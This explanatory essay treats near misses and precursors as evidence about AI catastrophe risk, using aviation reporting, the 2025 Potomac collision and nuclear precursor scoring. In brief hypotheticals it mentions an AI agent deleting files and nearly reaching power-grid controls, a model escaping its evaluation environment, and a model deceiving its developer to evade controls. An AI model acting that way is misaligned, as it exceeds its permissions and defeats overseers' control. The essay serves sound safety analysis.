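# Near misses and accident precursors as evidence about AI catastrophe

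## Judging safety before the first catastrophe

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a remaining defence held. An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. Industries where accidents are rare but severe, such as aviation and nuclear power, study both because too many people would die before there were enough accidents to produce useful statistics.

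Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. AI systems have harmed people, but none has yet caused a catastrophe, a disaster large enough to overwhelm a society's ability to cope. The companies that build the most capable systems tell customers, governments and the public that those systems are safe, or safe enough. Nobody can check a claim about AI catastrophes the way an insurer checks a forecast of house fires, by comparing it with the fires that follow, so the evidence has to come from lesser events and from how companies handle them.

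### What a clean record can show

The simplest argument for a technology's safety is that nothing terrible has happened so far. That is worth something, and statisticians can calculate how much. Suppose that catastrophes arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−rate × T). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5% and solve for the rate:

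e^(−rate × T) = 0.05

rate = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

By the rule of three, after T years without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate is about 3/T. Three years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only rates above about one a year, which few people believed in anyway. If the true rate were one per decade, there would still be a 74% chance of three years without a catastrophe, and at one per century the chance would be 97%. With no other evidence, it would take 300 catastrophe-free years to lower the upper limit to one per century.

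The rule works for counts as well as for years. After n trials without an event, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n per trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. None of the published series it examined included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations in one series to 12 in 100 in another, because smaller series had given the injury fewer chances to occur.

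Exposure is safety analysts' term for the amount of activity in which incidents could have arisen, such as flights, reactor-years or agent runs (an agent run is one task that an AI system carries out largely by itself). Even a very large amount of testing can involve less exposure than actual use. A developer that tests a model in a million runs without serious harm can put the risk below three in a million per run. If customers then start a billion runs a year, that limit would still allow up to 3,000 harmful events annually. Testing self-driving cars raises the same problem. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated that cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

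The upper limit of about one catastrophe a year is the worst case that fits the record, so it is a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that adopting such limits out of caution can lead to errors in later calculations and decisions. Starting from a prior meant to express ignorance does not help much either, because there are several standard priors of this kind and they disagree. After three clean years, one common choice gives an average rate of one catastrophe every three years and another gives one every six, and neither figure is based on facts about AI. They write that "it is better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should use everything known about the risk, including what was known before the clean record began.

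In such cases, the conclusion depends mostly on prior knowledge. An observer who gives even odds to a rate of one catastrophe per decade and a rate of one per century should, after three years without a catastrophe, favour the lower rate by only about 57 to 43. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) recalls an example from work with Bev Littlewood in 1993. An airliner's operation before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence that it would have no more than one accident per billion hours.

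The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation because a record that cannot support a claim under ideal conditions certainly cannot support it under real ones. AI is far from these ideal conditions. A developer that releases a new model every few months never accumulates three years of experience with any one model, and each new model can do things that the last one could not.

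An organisation can easily miss a minor incident, although everyone would notice a catastrophe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who meet a claim of zero adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. An empty incident log is weak evidence of safety if the organisation has a low detection rate, meaning that it notices and records only a small share of incidents.

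### Accidents, near misses and precursors

A pan of oil heating on a kitchen stove illustrates the terms. The accident, the event in which the serious harm occurs, would be a house fire that injures someone. A barrier is a defence that has to fail before the accident can happen. Here there are three: a cook who stays by the stove, a smoke alarm and a fire blanket. If the cook falls asleep and the oil catches fire, but the alarm wakes the cook, who smothers the flames with the blanket, that is a near miss in which two barriers prevented the accident. If the alarm had been dead and a passing lorry had woken the cook instead, it would still have been a near miss, but luck would have helped prevent the accident, and luck is much less reliable than a working alarm.

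The unattended pan and a flat battery in the smoke alarm are both precursors. The battery counts even when nobody is frying anything, because a failed alarm is one of the steps by which a pan fire becomes a house fire. "Incident" is the general word for any recorded unwanted event, whether or not it caused harm.

Engineers define near misses and precursors in different ways. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop spanning several dangerous industries, describes a near miss as a sequence of events that needed only one more event to end in an accident. On that view, a near miss is an especially severe precursor. The committee's summary in the academy's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors more broadly, as all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. It also notes that some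 organisations, including the US nuclear regulator, use the word only for events above a set level of severity. A high threshold can miss dangers that nobody anticipated, but a low one can overwhelm the people who read the reports with false alarms.

The same summary explains why the effort is worthwhile for an organisation that has never had a major accident. Precursors are far more common than accidents, so they can reveal a trend when there have been few accidents or none. They can also expose failure modes missing from the risk model. A near miss also does little harm. The National Academy of Engineering describes near misses as fragments of the history the organisation would have experienced if the accident had occurred.

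For AI, the most widely used official terms come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a chain of events in which one or more AI systems cause harm, directly or indirectly, whether through their development, their use or a malfunction. The harm must be of one of these types:

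- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. They define an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

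| Safety engineers' term | Nearest OECD term |
|---|---|
| Accident | Serious AI incident; at the largest scale, AI disaster |
| Near miss | AI hazard, or AI incident if some lesser harm occurred |
| Precursor | AI hazard, or AI incident if some lesser harm occurred |
| Incident | AI incident and AI hazard together |
| Barrier | None |

The overlap in the table arises because a near miss is always a near miss of some particular accident. Suppose that an AI agent deletes one company's files and that staff stop it just before it reaches the controls of a power grid. The deletion is an AI incident in the OECD's sense. The episode is also a near miss of a far worse accident, and a record that lists it only under "harm to property" will leave out this more important fact.

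Other definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly requires harm too, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, as safety science does. It uses "hazard" for a condition within a system, which is narrower than the OECD's meaning. Depending on the definition used, a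 collection of AI incidents may therefore contain no near misses.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a hazard is absent, contained or monitored, or that it would be handled. Public assurances often fail to distinguish these claims, although different evidence is relevant to each.

A developer may claim that the hazard is absent because the model is unable to do the harm or has no tendency to do it. If the claim is absolute ("the model cannot do this"), a single contrary event refutes it, however minor the consequences. If the claim is about a rate ("the model almost never does this"), one event shows little until we know how many opportunities the model had, and the arithmetic behind the rule of three then applies.

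A developer who relies on containment accepts that the model could do harm but claims that barriers keep it from reaching anything that matters. For instance, tests may take place in an evaluation environment, a computer system meant to be isolated from the outside world. An escape counts against the claim even if the model does nothing harmful once outside. A long period without escapes is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the barriers are strong or that no model has tried to get past them.

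An empty incident log is least informative about a developer's claim that it would detect harmful behaviour, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved model both produce one. The useful evidence comes from incidents that someone else noticed first. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were production failures of many kinds, so the figure does not carry over directly to dangerous behaviour by a model. It also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

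Last, a developer may claim that it would act on a warning by stopping the run, withdrawing the model or telling the authorities. This claim is more about people and their incentives than about software, so testing the model cannot confirm it. The staff's responses to earlier alarms, including false ones, do provide evidence.

One event can support some of these claims and undermine others. If a model escapes its evaluation environment and the monitor flags the escape within minutes, but nobody opens the alert for a week, then the event supports the claim that the company could detect an escape and contradicts the claims that it could contain the model and would act on a warning.

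### False claims and hollow claims

A safety claim is hollow if whoever makes it lacks the systems, checks or conduct that would support it. Suppose two households each say that their smoke alarm would wake them, but both alarms stay silent when a fire breaks out at night. The first household had tested its alarm every month, and the cause was a manufacturing fault that no owner could have found. The second had taken the battery out in spring to use in a radio. Both claims were false, but only the second was hollow. If a third household has never tested its alarm but insists that it works, and happens to be right, its claim is hollow even though it is true.

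An event alone can show that a company's safety claim was false, but to show that the claim was hollow, a critic also needs evidence of what the company knew, checked and did. This includes whether it ran the test it relied on, whether its monitoring covered the system and anyone read the alerts, and whether employees had raised the problem earlier and what happened next. Most of this evidence is in internal logs, messages and test results, which outsiders seldom see. A company can also make a hollow claim without lying, since it may sincerely believe something it never checked. Strigini criticizes developers who claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence, and this criticism doesn't depend on showing bad faith.

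Near misses help here because they warn a company that a barrier can fail. The company can fairly say that the first failure surprised it. That excuse is much weaker if the same barrier fails again in the same way and the company has changed nothing while repeating its assurance. However, the National Academy of Engineering points to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that anyone watching beforehand should have seen it coming. A fair judgement of what a company should have known therefore rests on documents from before the event.

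### Gathering reports and scoring events

Aviation and nuclear power have built different systems for learning from lesser events. In aviation, pilots, controllers and others report in confidence what went wrong, starting from what the National Academy of Engineering calls a common experiential understanding of a near miss, such as two aircraft almost colliding. These reports are a good way to find problems, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Nuclear regulators use an engineering model of the plant to estimate how close each event came to damaging the reactor's core. This method works only if engineers can already describe how a given failure could lead to a particular accident. The National Academy of Engineering warns that for new or immature technologies, it may be impossible even to define precisely which precursors people should report.

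## How aviation collects confidential near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, but narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. United told its own pilots about the incident, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such details to other airlines. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both flights among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976.

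### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. It launched a reporting programme in spring 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of it because the FAA can fine them and suspend their certificates. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space agency, to receive the reports. NASA also does aeronautics research and cannot punish pilots. The FAA funds the programme.

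Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, and pilots who have broken a rule have a particular reason to do so. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the system, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke the rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
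- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Shackelford's *Intentional operation of aircraft into IMC negates sanction waiver*, a law firm's note, describes a pilot who lost the protection under the first condition because the violation was deliberate.

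A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence against anyone. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as a radar recording, it can still open a case, and the pilot then needs the waiver. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report these to ASRS, and if they do, it forwards the reports to the authorities with the names attached.

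### From a report to an alert

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA recruits pilots and retired controllers and mechanics for this job, and forbids them to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They look for urgent hazards, group reports of the same event and choose which reports to analyze fully. If something is unclear, an analyst may call the reporter.

The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, which gives the pilot the proof needed for the waiver. Analysts then remove anything else in the report that could identify the reporter or other parties. They code the report under standard headings, add it to a public database and destroy the original. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

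This secrecy limits what analysts and outsiders can learn from the reports. Once analysts have returned the strip that identifies the reporter, they can no longer ask that person follow-up questions. Outsiders can search the database for a hazard, as journalists did for pilots' reports about the Boeing 737 MAX, but they cannot use it to establish what a particular airline knew and when. The database is therefore a poor tool for showing that a company's safety claims are unfounded.

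When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts the organisation responsible for it. In one case from 2023, two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA replied with a date by which it expected to correct the charts. In another case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross marking closed pavement, even though it already met the standards. NASA acknowledges that ASRS has no authority to correct problems itself and depends on others to cooperate.

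The system received 106,087 reports in 2023. It averaged about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. It had collected more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services have copied the model, and researchers have proposed a version for AI.

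### Why the number of reports is not a rate

NASA's *ASRS Database Report Sets* prefaces every collection of reports it publishes with caveats. The most important is that reporting is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of events gets reported. If 50 pilots report the same kind of event, it happened at least several times, but the true number could be 60 or 6,000.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. ASRS reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA called a surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". When reports to the charter operators' programme fell, ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* described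 encouraging signs of effective safety measures, although ACSF also planned to check for "reporting fatigue". Both organisations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be good news, the number of reports alone tells us little about safety.

NASA tried to measure incident rates by surveying pilots. Between 2001 and 2004 it asked more than 29,000 of them how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. The hours and flights should have supplied the exposure data that incident reports lack. But the National Research Council advised against using the results to measure rates or trends, as Wood (2009) reports in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*. According to the council's report for the National Academies, some questions had vague definitions, and others asked for facts that pilots would not have known without a later analysis of the flight. GAO, which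 audits for Congress, judged the survey's design more favorably in *Aviation Safety* (2009) but also found that sampling problems complicated the analysis.

### What aircraft and radar record automatically

Machines record uneventful flights as well as alarming ones, so analysts can use their data to calculate rates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the main sources in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Airlines download data from their aircraft's recorders and look for unusual events, a practice called flight-data monitoring. Software can use stored radar tracks to calculate how close any two aircraft came. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, which first issues a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution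 advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines these sources. It holds recorder data from more than 32 million flights, radar data from more than 120 million, and hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, de-identifies the airlines' data before sharing the results with over 250 participants. Even the NTSB sees only limited summaries of the airlines' data and needs the programme's approval to publish them.

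Automatic recording also has gaps. Only about 42% of flights record traffic advisories. Radar tracks show that two aircraft passed close together, but not whether their pilots were watching each other or what had confused them. A pilot's report can explain both, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

### Has reporting made flying safer?

NASA credits ASRS with helping to bring about several major changes, including training that teaches crews to work together and question one another, the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, and the collision-avoidance system. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a similar programme for air traffic controllers had received over 72,000 reports and led to well over 200 corrections of local procedures.

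These records show repairs, but it is hard to say how many accidents the repairs prevented. NASA calls that number unknowable. According to ACSF, accidents have declined over the past 20 years while flight hours have increased, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed during that time. Pilots' reports contributed to some of those changes, so even a perfect record of every other improvement would not isolate the effect of reporting. ASRS also serves the whole country, so there is no comparable group of US pilots without it. The best argument for reporting is still the one from 1974, when a warning existed but the people who needed it did not have it.

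### The collision over the Potomac

Fifty years later, another collision followed a much larger set of warnings. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. Homendy (2026), the agency's chair, presented the investigators' analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

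The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant circling to approach across the river. The helicopter was flying down Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airliners apart, although some Army pilots assumed it had.

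Most of the protection came from pilots' eyesight. Under a practice called visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft can take responsibility for avoiding it. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception kept them from hearing that it was "circling". The instructor pilot said they had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller agreed. It was dark, and the jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south.

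The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were on duty to split the work. About 20 seconds before the collision, an alarm sounded in the tower. Controllers there heard such alarms often, and many were for aircraft in no danger. The controller asked again whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button, which blocked most of that instruction. The instructor again said the crew had the jet in sight.

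The jet's collision-avoidance system gave a traffic advisory but no instruction to climb, because it suppresses avoidance instructions, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet during descent to limit false alarms. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew never realised that a collision was coming.

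### What the 15,214 close encounters were

After the accident, news reports widely quoted a figure of 15,214 events, which the aviation magazine FLYING described as near misses. The NTSB defines these events as occasions when a commercial airplane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. They occurred in about 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024.

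A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, whereas the FAA defines a near midair collision as an encounter in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart or a crew reports a danger of collision. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine passes in which one pilot was watching the other aircraft, but the radar data don't show which ones were dangerous. The aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically in only 85 of them, or about one for every 11,000 operations. The airplane was arriving in all 85.

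By coincidence, pilots also filed 85 reports through their airlines about close calls with helicopters near the airport, but these covered a different period and have nothing to do with the 85 radar events. The NTSB's figures show how strongly an observer's impression of the danger would have depended on the record consulted:

| Record for the Washington airport area | Number | Period | Who had access |
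|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 33 | 1988–2024 | Public |
| FAA database of near midair collisions, all aircraft | 30 | 1987–March 2021 | Public |
| Pilots' reports through airlines, airplanes and helicopters | 85 | February 2020–October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports, airplanes and helicopters | 26 | January 2011–August 2023 | FAA, ASIAS |
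| Controllers' mandatory reports, airplanes and helicopters | 90 | March 2013–March 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | October 2019–February 2025 | Army |
| Resolution advisories that helicopters triggered on airliners | 78 | 2021–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar: under 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | 15,214 | October 2021–December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: under 1,500 feet and 200 feet | 85 | October 2021–December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |

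The day after the crash, KAXE's *FAA data shows 30 near misses at Reagan Airport* (2025) could report only the 30 events in the FAA's public database, which the agency had stopped updating in 2021. In the few voluntary reports, pilots and controllers described helicopters above their permitted altitude, one controller doing two jobs, and sudden manoeuvres on the way to runway 33. The most recent ASRS report, from April 2024, came from a pilot who had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter on a different approach. The pilot asked for better separation between the two kinds of traffic.

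### Who held the data and why nobody acted

The FAA had access to nearly all of this information. At the NTSB's hearing, FAA officials acknowledged that the agency's air traffic organisation had missed the signs. One of its systems scanned radar data for risky encounters and flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy said the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules allowed visual separation, so reviewers could find a dangerous pass acceptable.

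No one at the FAA routinely counted the encounters either. Analysts used one of the radar systems mainly to study efficiency. The agency had no standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. Investigators made the first map of where the encounters clustered after the accident, and it showed a cluster at the collision site.

In the FAA's defence, a measure adjusted for the number of flights made the airport look safer than average. From February 2020 to February 2025 there were 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th out of 257, so an analyst using that measure to find the worst airports would have started elsewhere. But the system gives no resolution advisories to an airliner descending below 900 feet, so the measure did not cover the place where the collision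 happened. ASIAS had used these advisories to identify some risk near bridges farther from the runway.

Other organisations had less data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety and had no reports of near midair collisions from its pilots in the area. It was unaware that its helicopters regularly flew too high. In a 13-month sample of 523 mostly military helicopter flights along the stretch of Route 4 where the accident occurred, 49% exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off alerts in airliners, because nobody had told them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

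Some controllers recognised the danger and tried to remove it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes an almost identical event at the same place on 24 May 2013, when a regional jet abandoned its landing and narrowly avoided a helicopter. After that near miss, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating the section of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why the FAA had not adopted it. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart at risky places, but the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement".

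The controllers' experience is stronger evidence against the FAA than the 15,214 encounters. The meaning of the encounters became much clearer after the crash, but the proposals were made before it, so they are less open to the charge of hindsight. The same applies to the FAA's failure to document its chart reviews. Its rules required a review of each helicopter chart every year, but it could not produce a record of any such review for the Washington chart. Even before the accident, an assurance that regular reviews kept the route safe would have been unsupported.

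Confidential reporting also protected staff less than promised. Controllers said they felt comfortable using their own reporting programme, but some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist would not speak until her retirement was final, and then described events that staff should have reported but had not.

The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and later dropped the whole route. The NTSB has asked it to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and to publish a database of such encounters. The FAA has also been using AI tools since February 2025 to find places where helicopters and airplanes mix in heavy traffic, according to PRISM's *SafetyWire FEB 2026* (2026), an aviation safety newsletter. At Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, the FAA lowered the traffic circuit around the airport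 by 200 feet to keep aircraft there away from arrivals at neighbouring Burbank. Preliminary results showed fewer alerts from collision-avoidance systems, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026.

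## How nuclear regulators score events by their closeness to core damage

Before the Potomac collision, the FAA had no standard definition of an encounter that was too close. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants, has measured how close events came to core damage since the early 1980s. When a pump breaks or a plant loses its power supply, NRC analysts estimate the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given the failures that occurred. They call the result the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) and publish it with the plant's name.

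The core holds the reactor's fuel. In an emergency, control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds (a "reactor trip"), but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long afterwards. If no cooling water reaches the fuel, it eventually melts. Even then, the containment building around the reactor may keep radioactive material from reaching the public.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

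In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the risk of nuclear accidents with event trees, diagrams that follow a starting event through the success or failure of each barrier and give every path a probability. The NRC asked a review group, the Lewis Committee, to evaluate the study. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) quotes the committee's 1978 advice that the agency should use the same method to analyze precursors at working plants as they appeared.

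One accident precursor occurred on 24 September 1977 at the new Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, when a false signal cut the flow of water to a steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, so coolant escaped. The instruments seemed to show plenty of water in the system, and the operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps. They took about 20 minutes to understand the problem and close a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the core was unharmed.

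Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had supplied similar ones to other plants. In February 1978 one of its engineers warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage a core, and asked the company to send operators clearer instructions. As before the Dulles crash of 1974, the warning did not reach the people who needed it in time. The company still had not sent the instructions on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. That reactor was running at nearly full power, and its operators made the same mistake, misreading the instruments and cutting back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

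The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme that summer. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recalls a sense of urgency to find out whether other potential Three Mile Islands "were lurking about". The programme's first major report came out in June 1982. Its analysts had examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse received a score of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. More than 20 other events from before the Three Mile Island accident scored higher, including one at Three Mile Island in April 1978. Even if the NRC had ranked events by score in 1978, the Davis-Besse event, which best foreshadowed the accident, would not have been near the top. It was valuable because of the particular mistake the operators made, which a reader could learn only from an account of the event.

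### From a compulsory report to a score

Federal rules require a plant's owner to send the NRC a licensee event report when the plant departs from the basis of its licence or when a safety function fails or degrades. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would readily notice a missing report, and the penalties are severe. NASA's system for pilots, by contrast, uses voluntary reports without names. Anyone can search the NRC's database by plant and read the full analysis of each event, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page.

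Safety systems usually contain two or more parallel sets of equipment, and the rules generally don't require plant owners to report the failure of a single set. Analysts partly fill this gap by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional specialists.

A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, screens between 100 and 200 reports in a typical year. Its reviewers keep a report if it describes any of the following:

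- a reactor trip with complications
- a dangerous starting event, such as a coolant leak or the loss of offsite power, the electricity that a plant draws from the grid
- the failure of a safety system
- an event that the owner itself puts at or above the NRC's threshold for a precursor
- anything else that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

This step eliminates about 85% of reports. For each of the rest, an NRC analyst may first try a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions. If even that gives a very low probability of core damage, the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst changes the computer model of that plant, which contains its event trees, to match what happened. For example, if a generator failed, the analyst sets it to fail in the model. The analyst calculates a first score on the assumption that the crew repairs nothing, and then considers what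 repairs or improvised measures the crew could have managed in time. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

Analysts also look for faults that overlapped, searching up to a year of the plant's other reports. Suppose a backup generator fails its monthly test, and engineers work out that it had been broken since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out of service for five days of that month, the plant had no working backup for those five days, although nobody knew it at the time.

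The programme uses two measures. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of offsite power, analysts calculate the CCDP. If equipment was broken but nothing tested it, they calculate the increase in core damage probability over the period when it was broken. Both measures have the same scale:

| Score | NRC's term | Colour of an equivalent inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
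| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor | Green |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | White |
| From 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| From 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| From 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor | Red |

The colours come from a separate process in which the NRC rates shortcomings its inspectors find. When one of these ratings already covers an event, precursor analysts often use it instead of calculating their own score.

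For starting events, the lowest threshold can be higher than 1 in 1,000,000. Every plant trips occasionally, and the NRC doesn't want to count routine trips as precursors. For each plant, it therefore calculates the risk of core damage from losing the normal means of removing heat with all safety equipment intact, and excludes events that score lower. As a result, the NRC can exclude an event at one plant even though it scored higher than an event that counted at another. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused a trip and cut some of the offsite power. It scored 6 in 1,000,000, but did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in 1,000,000. Four months later, an event at the South Texas plant counted with a score of 4 in 1,000,000.

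### An invented example

A storm cuts offsite power to a hypothetical plant with two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. Each generator has a 0.03 probability of failing to start. If both fail, the core is damaged unless workers restore offsite power in time, and the probability that they don't is 0.1.

Because the power failure really happened, the analyst gives it a probability of 1. If both generators were available and their failures were independent, core damage required both to fail and the power to stay off:

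0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009

This is 9 in 100,000, which makes the night a precursor. Now suppose that one generator was already broken when the storm arrived. The analyst sets its chance of failure to 1:

1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

That is 3 in 1,000, about 33 times as high and well above the threshold for a significant precursor. The event tree has three outcomes:

| After the loss of offsite power | Both generators available | One already broken |
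|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.9991 | 0.97 |
| No generator runs, but power returns in time | 0.00081 | 0.027 |
| No generator runs and power stays off: core damage | 0.00009 | 0.003 |

In both cases the plant may have come through the night without trouble. The score is above zero because the analyst assigns the remaining generator its usual 3% chance of failure, even if it worked that night. If analysts treated every success as certain, all events that ended safely would score zero and could not be ranked.

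Something similar happened in February 1996, when a transformer shorted out during a storm and Unit 2 of the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost its offsite power. Both backup generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to the equipment it was meant to supply. Operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to connect it. The NRC scored the event at 0.002.

The score can be much higher when staff have to improvise. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling equipment for Unit 1. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes how workers fetched cable from the warehouse and rigged temporary power to other pumps. They saved the core, but the warehouse might not have had the cable, and the pumps might not have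 worked. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 39%.

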